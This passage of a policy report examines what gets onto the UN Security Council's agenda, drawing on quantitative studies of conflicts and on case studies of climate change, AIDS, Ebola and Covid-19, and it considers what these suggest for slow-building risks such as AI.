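Lundgren and Klamberg explain the pattern by the alternatives each country has to the Council. Russia has fewer than the United States, which can act through NATO or on its own and so has less reason to bring the matters it cares about most to a body where Russia and China have a say.

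This is plausible, but the evidence for individual countries is weaker than the evidence that the five differ. Lundgren and Klamberg acknowledge that other members may have raised conflicts near Russia to embarrass it. The result for China lost statistical significance when they used a different type of regression. They also name the Philippines as a Chinese trading partner that often came up at the Council, although they say elsewhere that the Council never held a meeting on that country's conflicts.

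The ten elected members have some influence too. Binder and Golub found that the hazard rate for a conflict reaching the agenda more than tripled when at least four of them had an alliance with the country at war. Elected members that bordered the conflict seemed to delay it, as permanent members did, although this result did not hold in every check. India, for example, has wanted to keep Sri Lanka's war away from the UN, and the dispute over Kashmir even more so.

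### Does disagreement keep a subject off the agenda?

Lundgren and Klamberg found that the Council is more likely to meet about a conflict when its permanent members are more divided over it, even though they are then less likely to agree on a response. They measured this division by how much the permanent members differed in their relations with each country at war, using the similarity of their alliances and foreign policies. The chance of a meeting was four percentage points higher for a conflict with fairly high disagreement (the 75th percentile) than for one with fairly low disagreement (the 25th).

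Their explanation is that a government can gain from a meeting that leads to no decision. In the 2010s, Western members repeatedly brought draft resolutions on Syria to the Council, knowing that Russia and China would veto them, so that they could defend their own position in public. The more the members' interests differ, the more likely at least one member cares enough to ask for a meeting, and meetings are easy to call.

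Binder and Golub found that conflicts take longer to reach the Security Council's agenda when its members disagree. When the permanent members' general positions were further apart, the rate at which conflicts reached the agenda was between a third and 60 per cent lower in the first weeks of a conflict, but the effect then wore off. Differences among the elected members lowered the rate by about 35 per cent throughout. They argue that it takes longer to assemble nine votes from governments that want different things.

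These findings conflict less than they seem to. Binder and Golub measured how far apart the members were each year across all issues at the UN General Assembly, so their figure is the same for every conflict in that year. Lundgren and Klamberg compared one conflict with another. A divided Council may be slow to take up new conflicts in general and still be most likely to meet on the ones that divide it.

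The results in Allen and Yuen's *Bargaining in the UN Security Council* (2022) are harder to reconcile with Lundgren and Klamberg's. Allen and Yuen found that the Council was much less likely to meet on an issue when the permanent members' preferences on it were further apart. They reason that meeting time is scarce, so a Council president will avoid subjects that are sure to end in a veto. They accept that governments sometimes want a veto on the record as a public statement, but treat this as the exception.

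Part of the difference may come from the studies' starting points. Allen and Yuen's *Action or inaction* (2020) records what the Council did each day from 1994 to 2013 about every item on its list of pending matters. Its data can show which listed items the Council neglects, but they leave out wars that never got onto the list, such as Sri Lanka's. Lundgren and Klamberg started from wars rather than from the Council's list.

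| Study | Starting point | What the researchers measured | Permanent members' interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren and Klamberg | 905 yearly records of countries in conflict, 1989–2019 | Whether the Council met on the country that year | Each member separately, and the average |
| Frederking and Patane | 40 larger conflicts, 1991–2013 | Number of meetings and resolutions | As a group |
| Binder and Golub | 276 episodes of civil conflict, 1990–2016 | Time until the first formal meeting | As a group |
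| Allen and Yuen | Items already on the Council's list, 1994–2013 | Meetings, consultations and texts, day by day | As a group |

Lundgren and Klamberg also counted how many meetings the Council held on each country, not just whether it held one, and disagreement still had a positive effect on the number. The way they counted meetings therefore does not explain the conflict with Allen and Yuen, and nobody seems to have settled it. Lundgren and Klamberg's account does fit the Council's record on Syria and Ukraine, where permanent members on opposite sides have held many meetings without expecting a resolution.

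### How much the monthly president can do

Allen and Yuen found that the Council was more likely to discuss issues that mattered to whichever country held the presidency. In a review of their book, *Bargaining in the Security Council*, Johansson (2023) explains that elected members holding the presidency favoured countries with politics similar to their own, wherever those countries were. Permanent members favoured countries outside their own region, which fits Binder and Golub's finding that permanent members keep the UN away from their neighbours.

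Johansson also found many mistakes in the book, including the wrong number of votes for a procedural decision and two identical charts with different titles. The errors he lists are mostly in the editing and the descriptions of UN law, and he still calls several of the conclusions useful. But the mistakes are a reason for someone else to repeat the statistical work.

Elected members have a reputation for using the presidency to promote thematic issues. In a collection of essays, *The United Nations After 75* (Mahmood, Beardsley and colleagues, 2022), Allen and Yuen report that elected presidents scheduled nearly twice as many thematic meetings as permanent ones. But elected members also hold twice as many presidencies, ten of every fifteen. If the figure is a total, an elected president schedules about as many thematic meetings in a month as a permanent one. The figure would then show that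 elected members schedule most thematic meetings, but not that each is more inclined to do so than a permanent member.

Individual cases are better evidence that a determined president can make a difference. When Poland held the presidency in 2018, it scheduled two open meetings on international law and the protection of civilians, which eventually led to a resolution. The next year it held a meeting on Georgia despite Russia's resistance. These examples come from Finke's *Conditional Agenda-Setting in the UN Security Council*, which examines when the presidency gives a country real influence over what the Council adopts.

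Finke reasoned that because a president serves for only a month, it can influence resolutions that members write in a hurry but not those that take long planning, such as peacekeeping mandates. From a collection of 82,165 speeches given at the Council between 1995 and 2020, he analysed the nearly 60,000 by Council members. A computer program placed each member on a scale for each year, based on the words its diplomats used. Members at one end mostly used procedural and diplomatic language, as Russia did for many years, while those at the other end spoke more about attacks, killings and other countries' misconduct, as the United States did.

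Finke then tested whether members voted with presidents whose speeches resembled their own. Almost 97 per cent of votes at the Council are in favour, so he focused on the 191 draft resolutions on which at least one member abstained or voted against. He classed 56 of these as dealing with urgent threats. On the others, how closely a member's speeches resembled the president's made no difference to its vote. On the urgent drafts, a member that spoke like the president had about an 81 per cent chance of voting in favour, and that chance fell steadily as their speeches diverged. Members at the opposite end of the scale from the president were more likely to abstain or vote against than to vote in favour.

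This supports Finke's argument, but only indirectly. He tested how members vote, not which subjects get a meeting, and he inferred the president's influence from the pattern of votes. He also classed drafts as urgent if their titles contained words such as "situation", "conflict" or "ceasefire". The Council uses "the situation in" a country as the title of many routine items, so some of those drafts may not have been urgent.

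If Finke is right, a president can easily hold a debate on a slow-building risk but has little control over a resolution that would commit the Council to years of work. The countries that draft resolutions have more control. Since the late 2000s, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have been the usual "penholders", the members that take the lead in writing resolutions on a given subject. *Dynamics of Co-Sponsorship across Member Categories in the United Nations Security Council* (Helou and Hosli, 2026), a study of who sponsored draft resolutions from 2009 to 2023, found that these three still play a prominent role, while elected members have influence mainly through co-sponsoring drafts and building coalitions.

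Elected members may be gaining influence over the agenda. Security Council Report (2026) finds that Western penholders now more often seek other members' support when they call for meetings, partly because elected members have demanded more say and partly because a divided Council makes wider support necessary.

### What carries over to a danger whose harm lies ahead

All these studies of wars begin with conflicts in which people have already died, or with items the Council has already listed, so a technology that may cause great harm in ten years would not appear in the data. The 35 per cent chance of a meeting for a conflict with 25 deaths is no basis for estimating the chance for a danger that has killed no one, because it applies to countries where people are already fighting.

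The effect of deaths and refugees is the finding least likely to apply to slow-building technological risks. Governments can dispute a forecast more easily than a count of the dead, which presumably makes these risks harder to get onto the agenda, but the studies cannot show how much harder.

The low hurdle for holding a meeting should also apply to technological risks such as AI, because the same voting rule covers every subject. Binder and Golub note that China and Russia, both permanent members, voted against taking up the situations in Zimbabwe in 2005 and Myanmar in 2006, but the Council discussed both anyway. Neither was a conventional war between armies, which suggests that nine willing members can bring in a subject that others think is outside the Council's remit.

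A committed sponsor should also matter for slow-building risks, and probably matters more for them because they seldom prompt emergency meetings. Lundgren and Klamberg's explanation depends on one member wanting a meeting enough to ask for it, and Allen and Yuen's depends on what the Council's president cares about. Both explanations can apply before anyone has died.

Some evidence also supports Kingdon's view that renewable mandates bring governments back to a subject. Lundgren and Klamberg found that the presence of a UN peacekeeping mission in a country strongly predicted Council meetings about that country, which is unsurprising because the Council has to renew most missions every six or twelve months.

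It is less clear whether disagreement would help get a slow-building risk onto the agenda. In a war, governments can use a meeting to blame an opponent. A slow-building risk may have no obvious culprit, so governments may gain less from arguing in public. If they do blame each other, for instance over who is developing a dangerous technology fastest, they may meet more often but find it even harder to agree on a text.

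The permanent members tend to keep their own interests off the Council's agenda, and they might do the same with technology. A government whose companies lead in a technology, and that can regulate them itself, has little reason to let fourteen other countries discuss it. Lundgren and Klamberg's account of the United States follows the same logic, but they tested it on wars, and nobody has done the same for technology.

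The Council sometimes acts before the worst has happened. *Resolving Civil Wars before They Start* (2015) examines how the Council's actions affect the chance that disputes over self-determination become civil wars. These disputes resemble slow-building risks more than wars do, but diplomats know who the parties are and have seen similar disputes turn violent. Climate change is a closer comparison, because much of its harm is still to come and members have disagreed, including in a 2021 vote, about whether the Council should address it.

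## What happened when the Council took up climate change?

The UN Security Council has discussed climate change since 2007, but its members have agreed on only one thematic text about it, a cautious statement in 2011. In 2021 Russia vetoed the only thematic draft resolution to reach a vote. Even so, by January 2026 the mandates of eleven UN missions mentioned climate change, and diplomats from eight Council members had just spent six days in Chad studying its effects. Supporters have kept attention on the subject mostly by means that opponents cannot block.

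### From the first debate to the first vote

The United Kingdom held the first debate during its presidency in April 2007, linking climate change to energy and security. Members disagreed about whether the subject belonged at the Council, and they still do. In 2009 the Pacific small island states persuaded the General Assembly to ask the Secretary-General for a report, in which he called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning it makes existing dangers worse.

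In July 2011, Germany, an elected member then serving as president, held a debate and secured the Council's only thematic text on climate change. All fifteen members accepted this presidential statement, which said that the effects of climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats" to peace. They also agreed that the Secretary-General's reports should, in relevant cases, include information on what climate change might mean for security.

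Seven years passed before the next debate on climate, which Sweden held in July 2018. Climate Diplomacy, a website run by the Berlin research organisation adelphi, reports that members held Arria-formula meetings on climate in 2013, 2015 and 2017, and raised the subject in formal meetings on water and on the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara.

The Dominican Republic held the next debate in January 2019, followed by Germany in July 2020, the United Kingdom in February 2021, Ireland in September 2021 and Niger in December 2021. The Council had held two debates on climate in eleven years and then six in three and a half, the kind of burst that Baumgartner and Jones would expect. Elected members presided over six of the eight. Several with a strong interest in climate happened to serve one after another, so each could build on the previous member's meeting.

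Agreeing on a text was much harder. In 2020 supporters drafted a resolution that would have given the Council regular reports on climate and security, a special representative for the subject and climate advisers in UN missions. The United States, China and Russia resisted, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*, and nobody put the draft to a vote.

The US position changed when Joe Biden became president in January 2021. By March his government wanted to join the states that promote the topic in the Council. In mid-2021 Security Council Report counted twelve members that supported the Council's work on climate and three, China, India and Russia, that had concerns. In December, after months of negotiation, the same twelve voted for a resolution and the same three did not.

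### The draft of December 2021

Ireland and Niger, both elected members, wrote the draft and brought it to a vote on 13 December 2021, while Niger held the presidency. The draft's main provision would have asked the Secretary-General to report within 24 months on how climate change affected security in the countries and regions already on the Council's agenda, and to recommend what to do about it (UN Security Council, 2021).

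The Council would also have asked him to make climate risk "a central component" of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. Peacekeeping staff would have received training on the subject within existing resources. The draft encouraged missions to consider climate in their work under the mandates they already had, and to appoint specialists like the one in Somalia. By welcoming the informal expert group that ten members had set up the year before, it would also have given the group the Council's formal recognition.

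None of this dealt with emissions, sanctions or the use of force. The preamble named the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) and the Paris Agreement as the primary forums for the global response. Nearly all governments negotiate on climate under the UNFCCC. The research organisation Crisis Group described the draft as relatively modest in *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021).

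The 2021 draft was also weaker than the 2020 version at keeping attention on climate change, because it asked for a single report instead of periodic ones. That report would have given the Council a reason to return to the subject by December 2023, but any further report would have needed a new decision, which could also have been vetoed.

Of the UN's 193 member states, 113 co-sponsored the draft resolution. Twelve Council members voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. The draft failed because Russia's vote counted as a veto.

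The official record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021) lists India as voting against, and India's ambassador told the Council that his country "had no option" but to do so. The Danish Institute for International Studies' *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026) instead reports that both China and India abstained. India has no veto, so its vote did not affect the result.

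After the vote, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, asked about the 80 countries that had not sponsored the draft, and presented the veto as a defence of their opinion. But a country that doesn't sponsor a draft may still support it. Kenya, which had not sponsored this one, voted for it, explaining that it had wanted a text everyone could accept.

### Why Russia, India and China objected

The three opponents thought the Council was the wrong body to deal with climate change, but none of them argued that the issue was unimportant. Their reasons are worth considering because similar ones could apply to other slow-building risks.

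India objected to moving climate decisions from the UNFCCC, which includes every country and works by consensus, to the Council, where most countries have no seat. It argued that the move would let a few states settle matters that affect everyone, and that several Council members had historically emitted the most greenhouse gas. India also suspected that discussing climate change as a security issue in New York would draw attention away from rich countries' failure to provide all the money they had promised poorer ones.

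Niger's ambassador replied that the Council had adopted resolutions on Covid-19 even though the World Health Organization exists. This precedent shows that the Council can act alongside a specialised body. But it does not resolve India's worry about power, because the draft's supporters could not promise that a later Council would stop at asking for reports.

Russia and China have consistently treated climate change as mainly a matter of economic development. Russia also argued that conflicts have local causes, and that a general focus on climate would distract the Council from them. It accused Western governments of blaming the weather for problems that their own colonial policies and military interventions had created. Russia, China and India proposed a separate draft on the Sahel that covered terrorism, poverty and weak government as well as climate. India said it would have supported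 a text limited to that region.

Russia also objected on grounds of sovereignty. Nebenzia called the draft a "ticking time bomb" because climate change affects every country, so it could be a pretext for putting almost any of them on the Council's agenda. He doubted that peacekeepers with a little training could judge how climate affected a conflict.

The text gave some protection against this, since the report would have covered only places already on the agenda. Nine members can also call a meeting on any country without a climate resolution. But the request to build climate into the UN's conflict-prevention strategies was not limited to those places, so the objection had some basis. A government that fears outside interference has some reason to worry about new official reports linking its droughts to international security.

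Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, voted in favour but accepted parts of the criticism. He said that a month earlier, at the UNFCCC's conference in Glasgow, some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed a retreat from previous climate commitments. He asked what they hoped to achieve in the Council that they had been unwilling to promise in Glasgow. He also wanted future work to look at the countries that cause climate change as well as those that suffer from it.

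The evidence for a direct link between climate and war is also contested, according to Security Council Report. Most supporters make the weaker claim that drought, hunger and displacement raise the risk of conflict where other causes are present. That claim is easier to defend but makes it harder to say what the Council should do differently in a particular war.

### Which governments present climate change as a security matter

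Sabrina Arias, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether the countries in most danger from climate change are, as one would expect, the keenest to call it a security threat. She used a machine-learning model to classify the speeches on climate change that governments gave at the General Assembly's annual meetings from 1970 to 2014, and summarised the results for Columbia University's school of international affairs (SIPA).

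She found the reverse. The Council's permanent members were 5.4 percentage points more likely than other states to present climate change as a security matter, and small island developing states were 6.4 points less likely. Security accounted for just over 15 per cent of the climate discussion.

Arias explains this in terms of who controls decisions. When a subject becomes a security matter, the Council's members gain influence over it and everyone else loses some. Small islands want attention, but they also care about international law, human rights and money for development, which the Council does not handle. She compares this to HIV/AIDS, which the Council took up in 2000. Attention and funding rose sharply, but the economic and human rights sides of the epidemic became lower priorities once most developing countries were no longer part of the discussion.

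The finding about permanent members groups all five together, although France and the United Kingdom have promoted the theme and Russia and China have resisted it. As in the studies of wars, the average may hide large differences, and France and the United Kingdom could account for much of the gap.

The data also stop in 2014, seven years before the vote. Arias names Kiribati, Tuvalu and the Maldives as among the most threatened states, yet Tuvalu and the Maldives sponsored the 2021 draft. That is compatible with her explanation if they wanted the Council to study the danger without taking charge of it, which is roughly what the draft proposed. Her conclusion that most UN members would not favour a larger role for the Council fits the evidence less well, since 113 of them supported at least a small one. She also overstates the draft when she says that it would have defined climate change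 as a threat to international peace and security, and so opened the way to sanctions. The draft refers only to a "key risk", and the Council must find a threat to the peace before it can impose sanctions.

As she expected, bodies with universal membership have made more progress. In March 2023, after a campaign by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change. The court answered in July 2025 that states have a duty to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system.

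### What carried the theme on after the veto

Florian Krampe and Cedric de Coning, who research peace operations and climate, wrote just after the vote that it would delay formal recognition by "another year or two" but would not stop the UN's work on the subject from growing. Recognition had still not come almost five years later, but the work did grow, and five arrangements explain most of that growth.

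**The Group of Friends on Climate and Security** consists of governments that want the UN to do more on the subject. Germany and Nauru founded it in August 2018 with 27 members, and it had 57 by May 2021 and more than 80 by 2026. States join by choice, whether or not they sit on the Council. Its agenda has two standing items, the UN staff who work on climate and security and current events in the Council. The group has no authority over the Council, but it lets ambassadors who leave the Council stay involved and those hoping for a seat learn about the subject beforehand.

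**The Climate Security Mechanism** supplies the expertise. The UN's political affairs department, development programme and environment programme set it up in 2018, and the peacekeeping department joined later. A small team in New York supports ten advisers abroad. Seven work in UN missions and offices in places such as Somalia, South Sudan and Afghanistan, and three work with regional organisations in the Lake Chad basin, the central Sahel and the Pacific. The advisers study local risks, such as clashes between farmers and herders over water, and help governments and UN staff plan for them.

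The Climate Security Mechanism is funded by voluntary donations rather than by the dues that all UN members must pay, which Security Council Report attributes to the political sensitivity of the subject. Opponents therefore cannot cut the Mechanism's funding in a budget negotiation, but a few donors can by giving less. The Mechanism's *CSM Annual Progress Report* (2026) shows that by the end of 2025, two-thirds of the way through the 2020 to 2028 period, it had raised $30.1 million, less than half of the $64.7 million it wanted. Germany gave $3.5 million of the $6.3 million raised in 2025.

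**The informal expert group** works like those on other themes. Ten Council members created it in 2020. All fifteen members attended the first meeting that November, along with four of the five countries about to join the Council, and discussed Somalia. Council members, usually elected ones, chair the group until their terms end. Ireland and Niger chaired it in 2021, and Guyana, Panama, South Korea and Slovenia did so in 2025.

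The group often meets shortly before the Council discusses a country or renews a mission there, according to Security Council Report's *Climate, Peace and Security* (2025). In 2025 it met on Afghanistan, the Horn of Africa, Central Africa, Haiti, West Africa and Libya, and planned a meeting on the Central African Republic. Its members also visited Nigeria in 2024 and Chad in December 2025. Building Trust's *Slovenia on the UN Security Council*, published by Slovenia's mission, lists eight members on the Chad visit, not including the United States, Russia or China.

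**The joint pledges** began in 2023, when Malta, Mozambique, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates promised to keep raising climate change during their terms, as some members had already done for women, peace and security. *Letter dated 30 December 2024 from the Permanent Representative of Malta* (Frazier, 2024) sets out the latest version on behalf of fourteen countries. Each promises to hold at least one climate-related Council meeting during its term, invite speakers who know the subject, try to get climate wording into the Council's texts, and coordinate with the presidents before and after it.

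The most visible result is the joint stake-out, a statement to reporters outside the Council chamber. The signatories choose a meeting already on the calendar, such as a briefing on Yemen, and one ambassador reads out their shared view of how climate change is affecting the country under discussion. They held eight stake-outs in 2024. A stake-out needs no vote, and opponents cannot amend it. It commits nobody to act, but the yearly letter to the Council's president puts the statements on record as official documents.

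**Climate wording in mission mandates** is the only one of the five that the Council itself has to adopt. A 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad basin mentioned the effects of climate change, and in 2018 the Council put similar wording into resolutions on its missions in Somalia, Mali, Darfur and the Central African Republic. In 2021 it did the same for Cyprus and Iraq, the first time it had done so for missions outside Africa. Typically, the Council notes the effects of climate change and asks the UN to assess the risks and plan for them. For Darfur, it also asked the Secretary-General to include these assessments in his regular reports.

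Most references to climate change are in the preamble, which sets out the Council's concerns, rather than in the operative part, which gives its instructions. Security Council Report points out that missions are more likely to carry out tasks listed in the operative part, and that these tasks also strengthen the case for funding. The Danish institute's count of eleven missions does not show how many have instructions on climate change, so it may overstate how much the wording changes what missions do.

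Opponents have found it easier to keep climate out of presidential statements than out of mandates. According to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022), most references in mandates survived the year after the veto, while a few members' resistance to climate wording blocked several presidential statements altogether. The voting rules probably explain much of the difference. Any one member can block a presidential statement, but a permanent member that wants to remove a sentence from a mandate against the majority's wishes may have to threaten to close the whole mission.

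| Arrangement | Began | Whose agreement it needs | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Friends | 2018 | Each state that joins | More than 80 states |
| Climate Security Mechanism | 2018 | Donors and the UN bodies that run it | Ten advisers, short of money |
| Informal expert group | 2020 | The Council members that take part | Still in place in April |
| Joint pledges | 2023 | Each Council member that signs | Seven signatories on the Council |
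| Wording in mission mandates | 2018 | Nine votes and no veto | Eleven missions in January, some missions shrinking |

### The United States changes sides again

The United States was among the countries behind the pledges in December 2024, but it left the group after Donald Trump returned to the presidency a month later. In September 2025 he told the General Assembly that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". Of the five permanent members, only France and the United Kingdom now support the Council's work on climate change.

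The Council held no formal meeting on climate in 2025 until November, when Sierra Leone's presidency arranged a briefing. Its title covered both the damage wars do to the environment and the risks from climate change. Russia had complained in 2021 that supporters of the theme ignored the damage from war, and had offered to bring it to the Council's attention. UN Press' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict* reports that Russia still objected at the briefing, saying that the claimed links had no scientific backing and that acting on them might mean interfering in states' internal affairs.

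The US representative said that the UN should go "back to basics", which for the Council meant work directly related to peace and security. He also complained about the emissions of another permanent member, clearly meaning China. China was more flexible, and its representative suggested that the Council could examine climate and security "on a case-by-case basis" in conflicts already on its agenda.

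China's position allows the expert group's country meetings and climate wording in individual mandates, but not a general resolution. The Danish institute thinks China has moved in this direction partly because African governments have argued for the theme themselves, which makes it harder to dismiss as a European project. It considers US opposition the bigger problem because it comes with funding cuts and a rejection of climate science.

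Lack of money now threatens the climate theme, even if nobody argues against it. The UN is short of cash and is cutting costs under a reform programme called UN80. Climate wording in a mandate lasts only as long as the mission does. The Council ended its missions in Mali and Sudan in 2023, and the one in Iraq closed at the end of 2025. All three had climate wording. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that other missions are drawing down.

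The expert group, the pledges and the Group of Friends all survived into 2026. Participants at the Berlin Climate and Security Conference (2026), held in New York that April, called them the "institutional scaffolding" for the theme at the Council. On 18 February, seven members took part in the United Nations' *Joint stakeout on Libya by the Security Council signatories* (2026): Denmark, France, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Panama and the United Kingdom.

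It is less clear what happened to the mandate wording, because there does not seem to be a published count of the mandates that kept their climate references when the Council renewed them in 2026. Speakers at the April conference worried that thematic tasks would suffer as missions shrank, and Nauru's ambassador, Lara Daniel, said that climate wording was difficult to keep in texts meant to apply everywhere. She was more hopeful about Africa, where missions already had climate advisers and instructions.

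In 2026, the Council's formal meetings were often on subjects related to climate change rather than climate change itself. The United States held one on energy and critical minerals in March, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo planned a debate on natural resources for July, according to Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast July 2026* (2026). The World Federation of United Nations Associations' *Civil Society Dialogue with H.E. Christina Markus Lassen* records that Denmark's ambassador named climate among her priorities for Denmark's presidency in August. But Denmark used its one signature event that month for a debate on food crises in war.

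The Danish institute similarly advises supporters to protect the wording they already have rather than seek a thematic resolution, and suggests that in some places they talk about floods, droughts and hunger instead of "climate change". Missions might then keep dealing with the same risks without provoking Washington, but it would be hard to tell whether the Council was still dealing with climate or had simply gone back to discussing food and water.

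### Lasting without agreement

Climate change shows that a theme can stay before the Council for nearly twenty years while permanent members oppose it. Supporters kept it there through measures that need only their own consent, such as expert groups and pledges. Opponents can refuse to take part in these but cannot block them.

In 2026 this informality was an advantage. The Council's formal sanctions committees and working groups need chairs whom all fifteen members accept, and a dispute over sanctions on Iran held up the appointments. On 19 August the ten elected members and five incoming members complained that the chairs had still not been appointed (Latvia's Foreign Ministry, *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies by the Elected Members*, 2026). The climate expert group chooses its own chairs, so the dispute could not stop it from meeting.

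Mission mandates expire, so opponents can try to delete the climate references at each renewal. In 2022 they mostly failed. The friction account would have predicted more deletions, since the Council could not agree on climate as a subject. But members were deciding on whole missions that most of them wanted to keep, and the climate references were kept with the rest. This suggests that a divisive theme is safer inside a renewable mandate that matters for other reasons than in one of its own. However, the evidence comes mainly from a year when the United States was supportive, and a US government that wants cheaper missions has more leverage over their mandates.

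These arrangements have not obliged the Council to return to climate change. Because it receives no regular report on the subject, the Council holds a formal meeting on it only when a president wants one. In 2025 the expert group met six times before the Council held a formal meeting on climate change.

The arrangements also depend on recruiting new elected members every year. The number of Council members who had signed the pledges fell from eleven at the end of 2024 to nine in 2025 and seven in February 2026. The signatories alone could have supplied the nine votes needed to hold a contested meeting in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 they would have needed two votes from other members.

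Denmark, Greece and Panama leave the Council at the end of 2026, which will cut the number of signatories from seven to four unless new members sign. Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe take their seats in January 2027. Austria, Portugal, and Trinidad and Tobago all sponsored the 2021 draft, and Austria and Portugal gave money to the Climate Security Mechanism in 2025. If those three sign and none of the other four drops out, there will again be seven signatories.

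Germany, which obtained the 2011 statement and is the Mechanism's largest donor, wanted a Council seat for 2027 and 2028 and said climate would be a high priority, but it did not get one. The Mechanism says it needs $7 million by the end of 2026 to keep its staff through 2028, more than it received in all of 2025.

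## What happened when the Council took up pandemics?

The Security Council has adopted six resolutions devoted to epidemics since 2000, all unanimously. It has never managed to adopt one on climate change, yet climate change has an expert group, a network of advisers and a set of pledges from Council members, and pandemics have none of these. The Council has responded to diseases that were already killing people but has done very little about future ones.

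### AIDS and a persistent ambassador

The Council first debated a disease in January 2000, when the United States held the presidency and Vice-President Al Gore came to speak about AIDS in Africa. In July it adopted resolution 1308, which warned that AIDS, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". Its practical measures were modest and mostly concerned peacekeepers, whom the Council wanted the UN to train to prevent infection.

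AIDS was a slow-building danger, since people can carry the virus for years before they fall ill, and no single event forced the Council to act. The Council took it up because Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador, wanted it to. Anwarul Karim Chowdhury, a former ambassador of Bangladesh, told the Inter Press Service news agency in 2011 that opposition to a new theme is temporary when a permanent member takes the initiative (*U.N. Political Body Digresses into 'Non-Security' Issues*, reprinted by Global Issues).

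The Council came back to AIDS several times up to 2005, and again in June 2011 under the presidency of Gabon, an elected member. At the 2011 meeting it adopted Resolution 1983, which encouraged peacekeeping missions to include HIV prevention and treatment in their work. India's ambassador, Hardeep Singh Puri, doubted that the subject belonged at the Council. He said that the countries with the most infections had nothing to do with conflict and that AIDS had not made them unstable. He had a point, because the countries with the highest infection rates, such as Botswana, were at peace.

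Members accepted AIDS as a topic anyway because the resolutions stayed close to the Council's ordinary work. Colin Keating, who then ran Security Council Report, said the 2011 decision dealt with AIDS in conflicts and what peacekeepers could do about it. He said most governments agreed that climate change was a potential threat, but not that it was an actual one yet.

Neither AIDS resolution fixed a date for the next discussion, so the theme depended on another ambassador wanting to revive it.

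### Ebola: six weeks from alarm to resolution

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa moved much faster. On 8 August 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a "public health emergency of international concern", then its highest formal alarm. On 18 September the Council adopted resolution 2177, which called the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" a threat to international peace and security. The Council had never said that about a disease before.

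The United States, which held the presidency that month, wrote the draft, and more than 130 countries co-sponsored it. The Council urged governments to lift general travel bans on the affected countries and to send staff and supplies. The next day the General Assembly backed the UN's first emergency health mission, which closed in July 2015, once the epidemic was fading.

In October 2018 the Council adopted its second Ebola resolution, 2439, during an outbreak in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups were attacking health workers. The Council condemned the attacks and demanded safe access for the people fighting the disease. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until July 2019, so the Council acted first. The Council already had a large peacekeeping mission in the area and discussed the country regularly.

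The table compares these dates with the Council's response to Covid-19.

| Outbreak | First public report | WHO emergency | Council resolution | Days from report | Days from emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 18 September 2014 | 179 | 41 |
| Ebola, DR Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 30 October 2018 | 90 | 260 days before it |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 1 July 2020 | 183 | 153 |

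The Council took almost exactly as long to respond to Covid-19 as to Ebola in 2014, counting from the first public report of each outbreak. It took nearly four times as long over Covid-19 if the count starts at the WHO's emergency declaration, but only because the WHO waited more than four months to declare an emergency in 2014 and one month in 2020.

That does not excuse the delay in 2020. Ebola had killed about 2,600 people when the Council adopted its resolution in 2014. By 1 July 2020 governments had reported more than 500,000 deaths from Covid-19, and the disease had reached nearly every country.

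### Why the Covid-19 resolution took so long

In March 2020 China held the presidency and did not schedule a meeting on the virus. Elected members pressed for one, and the Council held a closed video meeting on 9 April, 70 days after the WHO declared an international emergency. By then the Secretary-General had called for a ceasefire in every war so that health workers could reach people, and France and Tunisia were drafting a resolution to support his call.

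The text then stalled over two points, according to *New Threats to International Peace and Security* (Ochoa Martínez, 2023), an account by a diplomat who worked at Mexico's UN mission. The United States insisted on mentioning where the virus came from, which China would not accept. It also insisted on leaving out the WHO, which President Trump accused of favouring China. The members finally agreed on a text that mentioned neither the virus's origin nor the WHO.

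Resolution 2532 called for a general ceasefire and a pause of at least 90 days for humanitarian aid. It was weaker than the Ebola resolution in that the Council described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace and security.

The ceasefire call had little effect by the time the Council acted. The National Liberation Army in Colombia and the Communist Party of the Philippines had responded to the Secretary-General's appeal, but few armed groups kept to a truce, and those that had declared one were already fighting again. Ochoa Martínez calls the Council's support "extremely erratic and late".

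The UN General Assembly had been quicker. In April 2020 it approved a resolution on access to medicines, vaccines and equipment, which Mexico proposed and 179 countries co-sponsored. The Assembly could not meet in person and was approving texts by a procedure that let any one of its 193 members block a resolution by objecting. The need for agreement alone therefore does not explain the Security Council's delay. In the Council, the United States and China could also each reject the other's account of who was to blame.

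This only partly fits Lundgren and Klamberg's finding on disagreement over wars. Disagreement over Covid-19 delayed the decision, but it did not lead to an early meeting. In 2014 the permanent members had nothing to quarrel over, because none could blame another for Ebola.

The argument over the WHO ended when the Biden administration took office in January 2021. In February the United Kingdom, which held the Council's presidency, secured resolution 2565 on getting vaccines to people in war zones, and this time the Council acknowledged the WHO's role. Several governments later reported vaccine deliveries to peacekeepers and countries in conflict. Ochoa Martínez thinks it reasonable to assume that the resolution helped, though not enough.

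### After the emergency

The Council met in April 2022 to follow up its two Covid-19 resolutions, in what appears to be its last formal meeting on a pandemic itself. It also held a debate on Africa's recovery from Covid-19 during a Chinese presidency, and members often raised the virus when discussing particular wars. In July 2021, for example, part of the argument for keeping a border crossing open between Turkey and north-west Syria was that vaccines had to come through it.

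Ochoa Martínez compares the Council's work on pandemics with its work on other themes. The Council created committees on terrorism and on weapons of mass destruction, and a working group on children and armed conflict. It called for an informal expert group on women, peace and security, and some members set up a similar group on climate themselves. It has adopted resolutions on pandemics and discussed the subject in connection with conflicts already on its agenda, but it has created no body to keep working on it.

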